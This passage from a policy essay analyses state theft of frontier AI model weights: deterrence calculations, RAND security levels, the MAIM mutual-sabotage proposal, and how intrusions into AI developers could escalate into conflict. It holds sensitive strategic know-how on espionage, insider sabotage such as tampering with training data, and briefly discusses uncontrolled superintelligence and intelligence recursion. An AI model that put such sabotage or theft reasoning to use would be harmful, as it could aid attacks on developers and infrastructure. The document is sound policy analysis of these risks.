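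Racing makes sense in fewer cases. It is worthwhile only if the thief has the chips and researchers to keep pace, so that waiting will not restore the lead, and if the victim has secured its network before speeding up. The developer should speed up by using more compute and leave its safety tests unchanged. A government could help by giving the developer priority for chips or electricity.

If good security is years away, the victim will probably have its next model stolen too, whether or not it races. Restricting the thief's compute then looks more attractive, even if it hurts trade somewhat. If the next model would be much better at hacking than Claude Mythos, there is a good case for delaying it until the developer can protect it, even if that means losing the whole lead. Hospitals and water companies would be safer if a rival were four months ahead than if a hostile hacking unit had a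 stolen copy of that model.

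## Can the threat of a reply deter the theft?

A thief that keeps its access can steal each new model, so a victim state has more to gain from deterring future thefts than from punishing a past one. The two main ways to do this are making theft unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial) and threatening to penalize the thief afterwards (deterrence by punishment).

Deterrence does not have to work every time. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that nuclear deterrence is a misleading comparison because it aims to prevent every attack. Hacking is more like ordinary crime, which governments can reduce without eliminating. By that standard, a threat that halved attempts to steal frontier models would be a success, although a single theft of a very dangerous model could still do great harm.

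### The thief's calculation

Suppose a thief compares what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Let p be the chance that the theft succeeds and G the value of the stolen model to the thief. Let q be the chance that the victim catches, blames and punishes the thief, and C the cost of that punishment. The thief holds back when

p × G < q × C

The table assumes that the model is worth $1 billion to the thief and that the theft carries a 60 per cent chance of success, a 20 per cent chance of punishment and a penalty of $500 million. It shows what would have to change to deter the thief.

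| Case | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does the thief hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% × $1bn = $600m | 20% × $500m = $100m | No |
| Better security only | 9% × $1bn = $90m | 20% × $500m = $100m | Yes |
| Bigger penalty only | 60% × $1bn = $600m | 20% × $3.1bn = $620m | Yes |
| Moderate changes to all three | 20% × $1bn = $200m | 40% × $600m = $240m | Yes |
| Better security and the bigger penalty, but a far more valuable model | 9% × $100bn = $9bn | 20% × $3.1bn = $620m | No |

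To deter the theft with a single measure, the victim would have to improve security enough to cut the thief's chance of success from 60 per cent to below 10, or make the penalty more than six times larger. Catching more thieves would not be enough by itself, because even certain punishment would cost the thief only $500 million. Moderate changes to all three would work just as well and are probably easier to achieve.

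If the thief's leaders think the model will decide which country dominates the coming decades, they may value it at $100 billion or more, as in the last row. The penalty would then have to exceed $45 billion, even with the better security. A large gain makes denial a weaker deterrent too, but good security can still stop a thief who was not deterred, whereas a threat of punishment that fails to deter leaves the thief with the model.

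Whether the threat of a reply deters the theft depends on how much the thief believes the model is worth. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume, contains differing views on how much power very advanced AI would bring. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote one of the chapters, argues that such AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If leaders agreed with him, ordinary penalties would deter them more easily. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter, advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of such AI. He admits that governments have little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors.

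The formula also leaves out the resources each attempt takes. Mueller points out that denial works only if attacking takes significant resources, since an attacker who uses almost none on each try has little reason to stop. Eight independent attempts with a 9 per cent chance each would give a thief about a 53 per cent chance of at least one success. Defenders can make each attempt more demanding by wasting the intruder's time. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* adds that "persistent engagement", the American practice of continually disrupting hackers' operations, is also meant to make hackers use more resources.

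### Making the theft fail

The usual standard for judging how well a developer protects its model weights comes from Nevo and colleagues (RAND, 2024). Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, they identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should withstand |
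|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable services |

Developers do not publish a verified security level, so outsiders can only estimate it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that in 2025 the leading companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers. By then Anthropic had claimed protection against sophisticated non-state attackers, which would put it at roughly SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, the AI security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

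These estimates may be out of date, but there is no public evidence that any developer has reached SL5. The first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. For now, denial probably discourages gangs much more than it discourages the best intelligence services. Nye expected the same of cyber defences in general.

The higher levels are expensive, and a developer has to pay for them whether or not anyone attacks. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to the techniques developers use to build models. They found that the top two would probably require isolated, shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this might be impossible without government help.

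Protecting weights should disrupt daily work less, because a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. But a thief who finds the weights too hard to steal may go after the techniques instead, which can leak through a casual conversation or a conference talk. Mueller argues more generally that a defence may be worth little if it leaves some weak points, because the attacker can choose among them.

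### Why threats of punishment are weak

The chance of punishment is low because the victim has to detect the theft, identify the thief and then decide to act. If the chances of these steps are 80, 60 and 40 per cent, the chance of all three is about 19 per cent. Perfect detection would raise it to 24 per cent and perfect attribution to 32, but always punishing an identified thief would raise it to 48.

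These figures are assumptions too, but past cases suggest that the decision to act is often the weakest step. The United States shelved sanctions on China in 2018 and 2025 even though it knew whom it wanted to punish. A thief that saw this will expect a trade negotiation to protect it.

Late detection weakens the threat further, because the officials who ordered the theft may have changed jobs before any penalty arrives.

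A government hesitates to respond when it is unsure who is responsible, sometimes with good reason. Nye cites the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, which many people blamed on Russia. By 2015 the US Justice Department had traced it to a criminal gang. But Nye adds that an attacker never knows how good the victim's evidence is, so even imperfect attribution deters some attackers.

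The victim can impose one penalty without knowing who the thief is. If it publishes the intruder's code, software companies can fix the flaws the code relied on, making an expensive tool worthless. This could be a real loss for a spy agency that has spent years collecting such tools, but it is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

A government might compensate for a low chance of punishment by threatening something enormous. Mueller explains that this works for nuclear weapons because even a slight chance of catastrophe frightens people. Threatening catastrophe over a theft is much less believable. A thief who sees a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion penalty faces an expected loss of $500 million, compared with $600 million for a 60 per cent chance of a $1 billion penalty. The smaller threat deters more and is far less burdensome for the victim to carry out.

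Mueller, who writes about attacks meant to stop a rival's AI development, thinks China may not want to carry out any. It might prefer to let American companies lead and then copy their work, which would make espionage a priority. Theft is harder to deter than such attacks because a spy agency can hope that nobody will notice it. Mueller also observes that states sometimes carry out a threat simply because doing so is in their interest. Cutting off a thief's supply of advanced chips could be such a case, but a government that has already restricted those chips has less left to threaten.

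### Economic ties and norms

Nye adds two other restraints on hackers. The first is entanglement, meaning that an attack would also hurt the attacker because its economy and the victim's depend on each other. In 2009 China's military urged its government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank warned that this would cost China a great deal, and the government sided with the bank. Nye expects entanglement to restrain China more than North Korea, which has few links with the world economy.

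Economic entanglement probably does little to prevent model theft. A cyberattack that blacked out American cities would hurt Chinese companies that sell there, but copying a file would not disrupt the American economy. The thief would suffer only if the victim retaliated, and the same economic ties discourage the victim from retaliating.

Norms are the second restraint. A state that breaks a widely shared rule loses some of its reputation if others know who did it. Nye thought the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi at least gave the United States a clear standard to hold China to. But the agreement covers only theft for commercial gain, and the drop in hacking that followed did not last.

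Brundage suggests a more modest norm, in which the United States and China agree on how well the leading developers must guard their frontier models. They might agree because both want to keep these models away from terrorists and smaller states. Each might even prefer the other's models to be secure, just as it would prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be. Such an agreement would be easier to keep than a ban on spying, because neither country would have to rely on the other's spies to obey it. It would also strengthen deterrence by denial.

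### Support for a national deterrence strategy

*AI Security Priorities* surveyed experts on what would do most to improve AI security. Interviews with five people produced a list of projects, and 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society could then add to the list and rate each project's importance. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI ranked first, with 46.89 points, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with developers, with 46.75.

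That lead means very little. Participants used a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top mark as 100 points but the next one as only 10. The published figures imply that nine people rated the deterrence strategy and four of them gave it the top mark. If one of those four had chosen the next mark down, the strategy would have come seventh. The raters also disagreed more about this strategy than about the average project. The ranking is decent evidence that several well-informed people consider such a strategy very important, but not that experts in general put it first.

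The paper's proposal is more useful than its ranking. The paper proposes that the US government write a detailed, mostly classified plan telling departments how to respond to different kinds of theft or sabotage. A short public statement would then warn other states of consequences without saying exactly what they would be.

The classified plan seems worth having even if the public statement deters nobody. Officials who had already agreed on penalties and checked their legal powers could act within weeks, while the stolen model was still near the frontier. According to the paper, no office is now responsible for preparing such a plan.

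*AI Security Priorities* also warns that a public statement could backfire. If a government calls particular AI systems strategic assets, rivals learn that those systems are valuable and perhaps poorly protected. The risk is greatest for unreleased models. A government can reduce it by making the statement cover all frontier models without naming any.

### Clear red lines or deliberate vagueness?

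No state appears to have published a policy on how it would respond to the theft of model weights. *AI Security Priorities* says the United States has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned models or to punish attacks on them. The closest it has come to such a commitment is the 2022 act on trade-secret theft, whose sanctions the president can waive, and the White House's vague promise in April 2026 to hold distillers accountable.

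A state's declaratory policy, or what it says in advance about how it would respond, can be precise or vague. Brundage prefers a range of penalties with a clear trigger for each, because this makes the rules more believable. He is writing about international safety standards, but the reasoning also applies to theft, since a penalty can't deter a thief that doesn't know about it.

Nye warns that if a state describes its responses too exactly, an opponent can stay just below the point that triggers the next response. A red line around weights, for example, might encourage a rival to distil the model or steal its code instead. Mueller sees the same danger, and adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments and often fail to honour them. American and Russian leaders have both broken such commitments in the past decade. Failing to carry out a threat is worse than never making it, because the next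 thief will remember the failure.

The best compromise is probably for a government to define the offence clearly but reveal only part of its planned response. It could say that it will treat copying a frontier model's weights as a serious hostile act, whether the thief is a company or an intelligence service, and that lesser thefts may also have consequences. It could promise one minimum penalty and keep the rest of its plans secret.

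That minimum has to be small enough for the government to impose even when it wants something else from the thief. Sanctions on the companies that use the stolen model might qualify, since the United States imposed similar ones over Google's secrets in October 2026, during its trade truce with China. Such sanctions might deter a company that hoped to sell the model abroad, especially if better security had already made the theft likely to fail, but they would not deter a state that expected the model to make it far more powerful.

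## What part does theft play in deterrence by mutual sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten a rival with sabotage if it bids for AI dominance. Unlike sanctions for stealing a model, this threat is not a response to theft. But MAIM depends on spies getting into AI companies, and spies who can do that can often steal the model too.

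### The danger and the ladder

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state with sole control of it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other states to see both outcomes as threats to their survival and to act before either happens.

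The route they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. A small lead at the start could grow too large for anyone to close.

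Rivals would begin by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could openly attack its computers or power supply, then bomb its data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. This escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down at each step.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because states already have both a motive to sabotage a dangerous project and the means to do so. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, put data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and eventually let rivals inspect them.

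In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely states are to behave this way by breaking the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a prediction can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not.

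### Three places where theft comes in

A state needs to know about a rival's recursion before it can sabotage it, and spying provides that warning. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that little separates spying to monitor a rival from stealing its secrets to overtake it. An intruder who can read a developer's research plans may need only a few more passwords to reach the weights.

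Theft also matters because terrorists and criminals could steal the weights. A threat of sabotage does little to deter a group with no data centres, so the strategy relies on keeping the weights away from such groups. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could keep a superpower out, and their security advice focuses instead on stopping terrorists and untrustworthy insiders.

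Finally, a trailing state can steal models to keep up. The paper's diagram of the ladder puts stolen model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, although theft, unlike sabotage, leaves the victim's project undamaged. A reader defending the paper, in a comment under an article by two of its critics, reasoned that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between states. But it narrows the gap by giving a second state the dangerous model, which doesn't stop either state from losing control of it.

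### Can security be both strong and weak enough?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify a conflict between the first two of these roles. Security has to be strong enough to keep the weights from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. They also say that stability depends on "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will tolerate. If spies take longer than that to notice, the threat of sabotage won't deter the state from advancing.

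The table shows the conflict at four of the five security levels that Nevo and colleagues defined for RAND. It leaves out the lowest, which stops only amateurs.

| Security level | Does it keep criminal gangs out? | Can a leading intelligence service watch the project from inside? | Can that service steal the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| SL3 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| SL4 | Yes | Only by making it a top priority | Only by making it a top priority |
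| SL5 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

SL3 seems to meet both demands. Delaney similarly advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue SL5. With weaker security, rivals could see more and could sabotage a project by hacking it, without resorting to missiles.

However, SL3 protects only the developer's copy. Once a foreign service has stolen the weights, criminals can try to steal them from that service, or a contractor can sell them. Suppose the original has a 10 per cent chance of leaking to a criminal group each year. If three foreign services each hold a copy with the same risk, the chance of at least one leak rises to 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). Allowing rival states to steal the model therefore undermines the goal of keeping it from criminals.

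The defences needed to meet SL3 also change over time. AI models that are good at hacking let gangs attempt operations that used to need an intelligence service. As gangs become more capable, it gets harder to build a defence that stops them but still lets intelligence services in.

SL4 has a different weakness. A rival could get in only with a top-priority operation, and it might not launch one until something alarmed it. By then the recursion could be well under way.

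A better answer is to let rivals see the project without giving them access to the weights. The developer would guard the weights as well as it could, while its government let foreign inspectors check where the chips were and roughly what they were being used for. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Barnett and Scher compare such arrangements to the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other fly reconnaissance planes over their territory.

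States would first have to agree to inspections, which poses a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* that a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs those inspections to detect the crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with vague lines and clarify them by talking, and that early, limited sabotage can itself show a rival where the line is. That could work, but such sabotage would mean attacking a nuclear power.

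Inspections can let rivals see what a project is doing, but security strong enough to keep hackers out would still deprive rivals of the mildest forms of sabotage. The remaining ways to stop the project, such as attacking power stations or buildings, would be more violent. No level of security by itself can both prevent theft and leave a project visible and open to mild sabotage.

### Does a successful theft calm the rival?

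There is a good argument that the option of theft reduces a trailing state's incentive to attack the leader. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. Delaney adds that if a trailing state can keep stealing weights well into recursive self-improvement, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it came to believe it could neither disrupt its rivals' work nor steal their best models.

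Two formal models help show how this works. In the first, from *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage. It knows whether it would use that advantage against its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not. The leader can signal restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict.

That game assumes that the leader gets its advantage unless the rival attacks. Theft makes this less certain, so a simple version can add the chance d that the leader really pulls ahead. Let r be the chance that it would then abuse its position, L the rival's loss if it did, and W the cost of war to the rival. The rival holds back when

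d × r × L < W

The table uses invented values of 50 per cent for r, 100 for L and 30 for W.

| Situation | Chance the leader pulls ahead (d) | Rival's expected loss | Does the rival hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has no access | 90% | 45 | No |
| It steals every new model and has plenty of chips | 40% | 20 | Yes |
| It steals every new model but has few chips | 70% | 35 | No |
| The victim discovers the theft and shuts it out | 90% | 45 | No |

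The last row is the most worrying. A victim that discovers a theft will tighten its security, and suddenly losing access could frighten the thief more than never having had it. A single stolen copy also does little to reassure the thief during a recursion, because the next generation of models soon makes it obsolete.

The third row reflects Delaney's own objection that China might fall behind even with the same models, because it has less compute than the United States. If AI systems do the research, a thief with a sixth of the leader's chips can run only a sixth as many researchers of the same quality.

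*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why waiting is so much harder in such a race than in a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the other side's arsenal, D the damage if the strike fails and I the cost of making the attempt. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize has to exceed 102 when the strike has an even chance, but 1,920 when it has a 5 per cent chance. Weapons that are likely to survive an attack therefore make patience the better choice. In the AI race, the model assumes that whoever comes second ends up with almost nothing, so patience has no such reward.

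A state that can steal the winner's model would still have a frontier model if it lost the race, which gives it some reason to wait rather than resort to sabotage. So repeated theft may be one of the few things that would make a fast race less tense, at least while the thief has enough chips and the victim doesn't notice.

Theft could still make the race less safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an earlier model in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because developers skimp on safety. A thief learns exactly how good the leader's AI model is, and a leader that discovers the theft learns that its rival is close behind. Both then have more reason to skimp on safety.

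### Does MAIM give the victim grounds to reply?

Theft alone does not give the victim grounds for sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Those grounds are a rival's bid for dominance, and stealing a model to catch up is closer to the opposite. If the thief used the model to start recursive self-improvement, the victim could justify sabotaging that project, but it could do so even if the thief had developed the model itself.

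The victim would not need to know who had stolen the model. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM aims to stop a dangerous project in advance, so a state has to know who is running the project but doesn't have to establish who committed past wrongs.

The victim of a theft may also be in the wrong. If an American company was running a recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI, when China stole its weights, China could call the theft a mild and justified response. American retaliation would then look like punishment for enforcing the rules against recursion.

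*AI Security Priorities* takes the opposite approach and proposes a deterrence strategy that would punish the theft itself. The two policies are hard to combine because the United States would be punishing Chinese spies for infiltrating OpenAI while relying on its own spies inside DeepSeek to learn whether sabotage was necessary.

A government could try to tolerate intruders who only look and punish those who copy. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for this during the Cold War by tacitly giving each other some room to spy. But Arnold recalls that botched spying missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation, and he doubts that either side would necessarily accept the other's espionage for the sake of stability. The distinction is also hard to enforce, because the victim first sees an intruder in its network and may not learn for weeks what the intruder took.

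### The critics and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. For example, a nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, and early-warning systems can detect the missiles, whereas AI improves gradually and partly in secret. A country could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. They also argue that a country could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

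Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is irrelevant. A state that threatens nuclear revenge must know who attacked it and have weapons that survive the attack, while under MAIM a state only has to disrupt a rival's project. They say a fleet of AIs building its own successors would be a clear enough red line, and that vague red lines can deter too. Their example is that US generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the American power grid with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is.

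The first part of this reply is convincing, but the example supports their critics' case as much as their own. If fear of American retaliation keeps hackers from attacking power stations, it could also keep saboteurs from attacking data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project.

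Arnold questions how reliable the warning would be. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected. A breakthrough might also happen too fast for anyone to respond, or in one of many laboratories that nobody was watching closely.

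Even good monitoring would produce many false alarms if attempts at recursion are rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival attempts one in a given year, and that spies detect 90 per cent of real attempts but also report an attempt in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance of a true alarm in a given year is then 1.8 per cent and the chance of a false alarm is 9.8 per cent, so about 85 per cent of alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, about a third of alarms would still be false.

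Stolen weights could help with deterrence by mutual sabotage, because a state that holds its rival's model can test what the model does instead of guessing from chip counts. The weights would show less about how the rival was using the model.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM's inspections would reduce the problem. States would worry about each other's projects even without MAIM, but a government that has prepared sabotage plans and believes it is entitled to use them can more easily act on a false alarm.

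Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, make the broadest case against deterrence by mutual sabotage. They call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. They doubt that it would deter anyone, because a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

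Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the first charge that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They reply to the second that MAIM is useful even against a state that races regardless, because that state would have to spend money fortifying its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

The threat of theft weakens that last argument. Criminals and foreign spies want a developer's weights, so it has good reasons to fortify its systems even if it does not seek to dominate anyone. A rival that reads strong security as a sign of aggression could mistake an ordinary precaution, perhaps one prompted by the rival's own earlier theft, for preparation for a recursion.

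Abecassis adds that sabotage would only delay a project, as Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. In the tabletop exercises he had seen by April 2025, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly, though he admits that the sample was small. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage would delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. They do not claim that sabotage would stop it for good.

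### Resilience in place of vulnerability

Since that exchange, some researchers have proposed seeking stability through strong defences. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, whereas MAIM would make first strikes routine. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect its own by hiding, dispersing and fortifying them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

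This policy is much easier for a developer worried about theft to follow, because good security no longer counts as a provocation. But Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI. China presumably wants to know as much about American AI, and neither will get what it wants if both hide their projects well.

Mazarr thinks this matters less than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, without a moment when one country can dominate the rest. If he is right, a rival that can no longer steal the latest model will fall behind slowly and have time to adjust. But if AI rapidly improves itself, shutting out a rival's spies may be the most alarming thing a leading state can do.

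Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would normally start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might take the risk if it were evident that its rival's AI was improving explosively. Spies who had been stealing the rival's models could well supply that evidence.

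## How could a theft or the reply to it lead to a wider conflict?

A model theft could lead to fighting even if neither government wanted a war, because each might misread what the other's hackers were doing. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. A roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

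### Why spying looks like sabotage

Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), applied the idea to hacking. A state can build a missile at home, but hackers who want to do serious damage to a network usually have to break into it and study it first. A government that wants the option of sabotage in a future war therefore has to enter its rival's networks in peacetime. Governments also break in for defensive reasons. The NSA once got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned whom they had attacked and whom they planned to attack next.

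An intruder can also switch from spying to sabotage. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, cite some evidence that the hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 had begun by spying. This makes it hard for a state to reassure its rival, because even if it sincerely promised only to spy, it could change its mind later.

Officials often infer an intruder's purpose from the target. In 2023 the NSA and private researchers warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into water, power and port systems on the American mainland and in Guam. Harding told Congress in *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* that this access could let Beijing disrupt life around the bases from which American troops would leave for a war in the Pacific. In February 2024 American agencies said they had high confidence that the group was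 preparing to disrupt infrastructure, partly because its targets did not fit ordinary espionage, since a water company, for example, has few secrets that a foreign government would want.

That inference is reasonable, though Buchanan and Cunningham warn that the target is only a hint of the intruder's intent. The hint is much less useful when the target is an AI developer, whose computers hold some of the world's most valuable secrets and are also worth sabotaging.

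### An intruder in the training cluster

Suppose an American developer finds an intruder in the cluster where it is training its next model. At first the security staff know only that someone has taken over an administrator's account. The intruder could use it to copy the weights, but could also delete them or tamper with the training data, so the staff look for clues to the intruder's purpose. The table applies some of the clues Buchanan and Cunningham discuss to this case, and adds one about copied files.

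| Clue | What it suggests | Why it is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Large files have left the network | Theft | The intruder can still damage the originals |
| The break-in began just before a political crisis | A plan to influence the crisis | Governments also spy more in a crisis |
| The intruder made little effort to hide | A plan to strike soon | The intruder may be careless |
| Someone has made small changes to files | A test of sabotage | The intruder may be covering its tracks |

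Officials can draw different conclusions from the same clue depending on what they already believe. To use invented figures, suppose investigators find changes to a computer system that an intruder preparing sabotage would make 90 per cent of the time and a thief 30 per cent of the time. Officials who initially put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent should raise it to 25 per cent. If a crisis over Taiwan had already led them to put it at 50 per cent, they should raise it to 75 per cent. A theft that would normally lead to a diplomatic protest could therefore look, during a crisis, like the start of an attack.

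Officials then have to decide what to do while still unsure. Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why officials might strike first. They may fear losing a military advantage if they wait, or assume the worst of a rival they already distrust. Anger makes people more willing to take risks. An intrusion that specialists would consider routine may also alarm senior officials, and the specialists may not be part of the discussion.

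In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, hackers broke into American military logistics and communications networks. A general on the Joint Staff worried that they could disrupt a deployment. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

The developer can stop training, remove the intruder and restore the model from a clean backup, which might take days or weeks. An army that finds an intruder in its command network during a crisis is in a worse position, because it may not be able to switch off its communications for an hour. Good offline backups therefore give the developer's government much less reason to strike first.

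### The victim's own search

If the victim hacks into the thief's computers to search for the stolen copy, the thief could mistake the search for preparation for an attack. The United States took this risk with Russia in the late 1990s, when it hacked into Russian computers to learn more about intruders who had been copying files from American networks.

A state that stole a model is better placed to interpret such a search, because it knows what it stole and can guess what the intruder wants. But the unit that carried out the theft may be the only part of the government that knows about it. If another department finds the American hackers, its staff may not know there is a stolen model to look for, and may report the intrusion as preparation for war.

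The risk of escalation also depends on where the copy is stored. Searching a commercial cloud account would probably cause little alarm. If the copy were on a network that also supported missile forces, the same search could look like an attempt to disable those forces. Deleting the copy would be more alarming, because the thief would see someone destroying data on a military network and could not know whether the destruction would stop there.

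The American policy of "defending forward" adds to the danger because it can put American hackers in a foreign network before any theft has occurred. Washington could not explain their presence there as a search for stolen files.

### Why hacking has seldom led to fighting

So far, states have rarely answered hacking with force. A Cato Institute paper examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found few aggressive attacks. The attacks did not generally provoke or deter further attacks.

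Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) explains why hacking is an imperfect way to escalate a conflict. A state that wants to retaliate by hacking may not have access to a suitable target when it needs it, and the effects are uncertain and often small. A state that uses its secret access to a network may also lose that source of intelligence. Cyberattacks usually do too little harm for bombing to seem a sensible response.

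Surveys support the last point. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, to read about an attack on US infrastructure. Schneider's 2018 slides on the design list nine versions, which varied the means of attack and its consequences. Kreps and Schneider, who published the research in a journal in 2019, reported in Good Authority that 42 per cent supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack that killed thousands. Support was 55 per cent when the deaths were caused by conventional weapons and 62 per cent after a nuclear attack. Respondents seemed to judge hacking more leniently than bombing, but a large minority still supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack.

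Evidence from war games also indicated that American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force, Schneider and Kreps wrote. Schneider studied games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior players, according to her article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes other games and a survey of 800 people. In the survey, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted an escalatory offensive response.

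However, a newer experiment found more escalation after cyberattacks than after armed attacks. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at the West Point military academy a scenario in which either a cyberattack or an armed attack caused casualties among American soldiers and civilians in Somalia. The attacker was Iran's army, a group it sponsored or a group with no known sponsor. After a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent of the cadets chose a reply that the researchers counted as escalation, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed attack.

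The gap arises partly because moving from hacking to physical force counted as escalation, which gave cadets answering a cyberattack more ways to escalate. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. More importantly, about a third of cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force. They mostly targeted the group rather than Iran, and replies to cyberattacks were milder overall than replies to armed attacks.

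Nearly all this research deals mainly with attacks that cause damage. A theft leaves the victim's computers working, which should make force even less likely. But the evidence is also limited because almost none of the real cases happened during a military crisis between great powers. Buchanan and Cunningham found no such crisis between the United States and China since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s.

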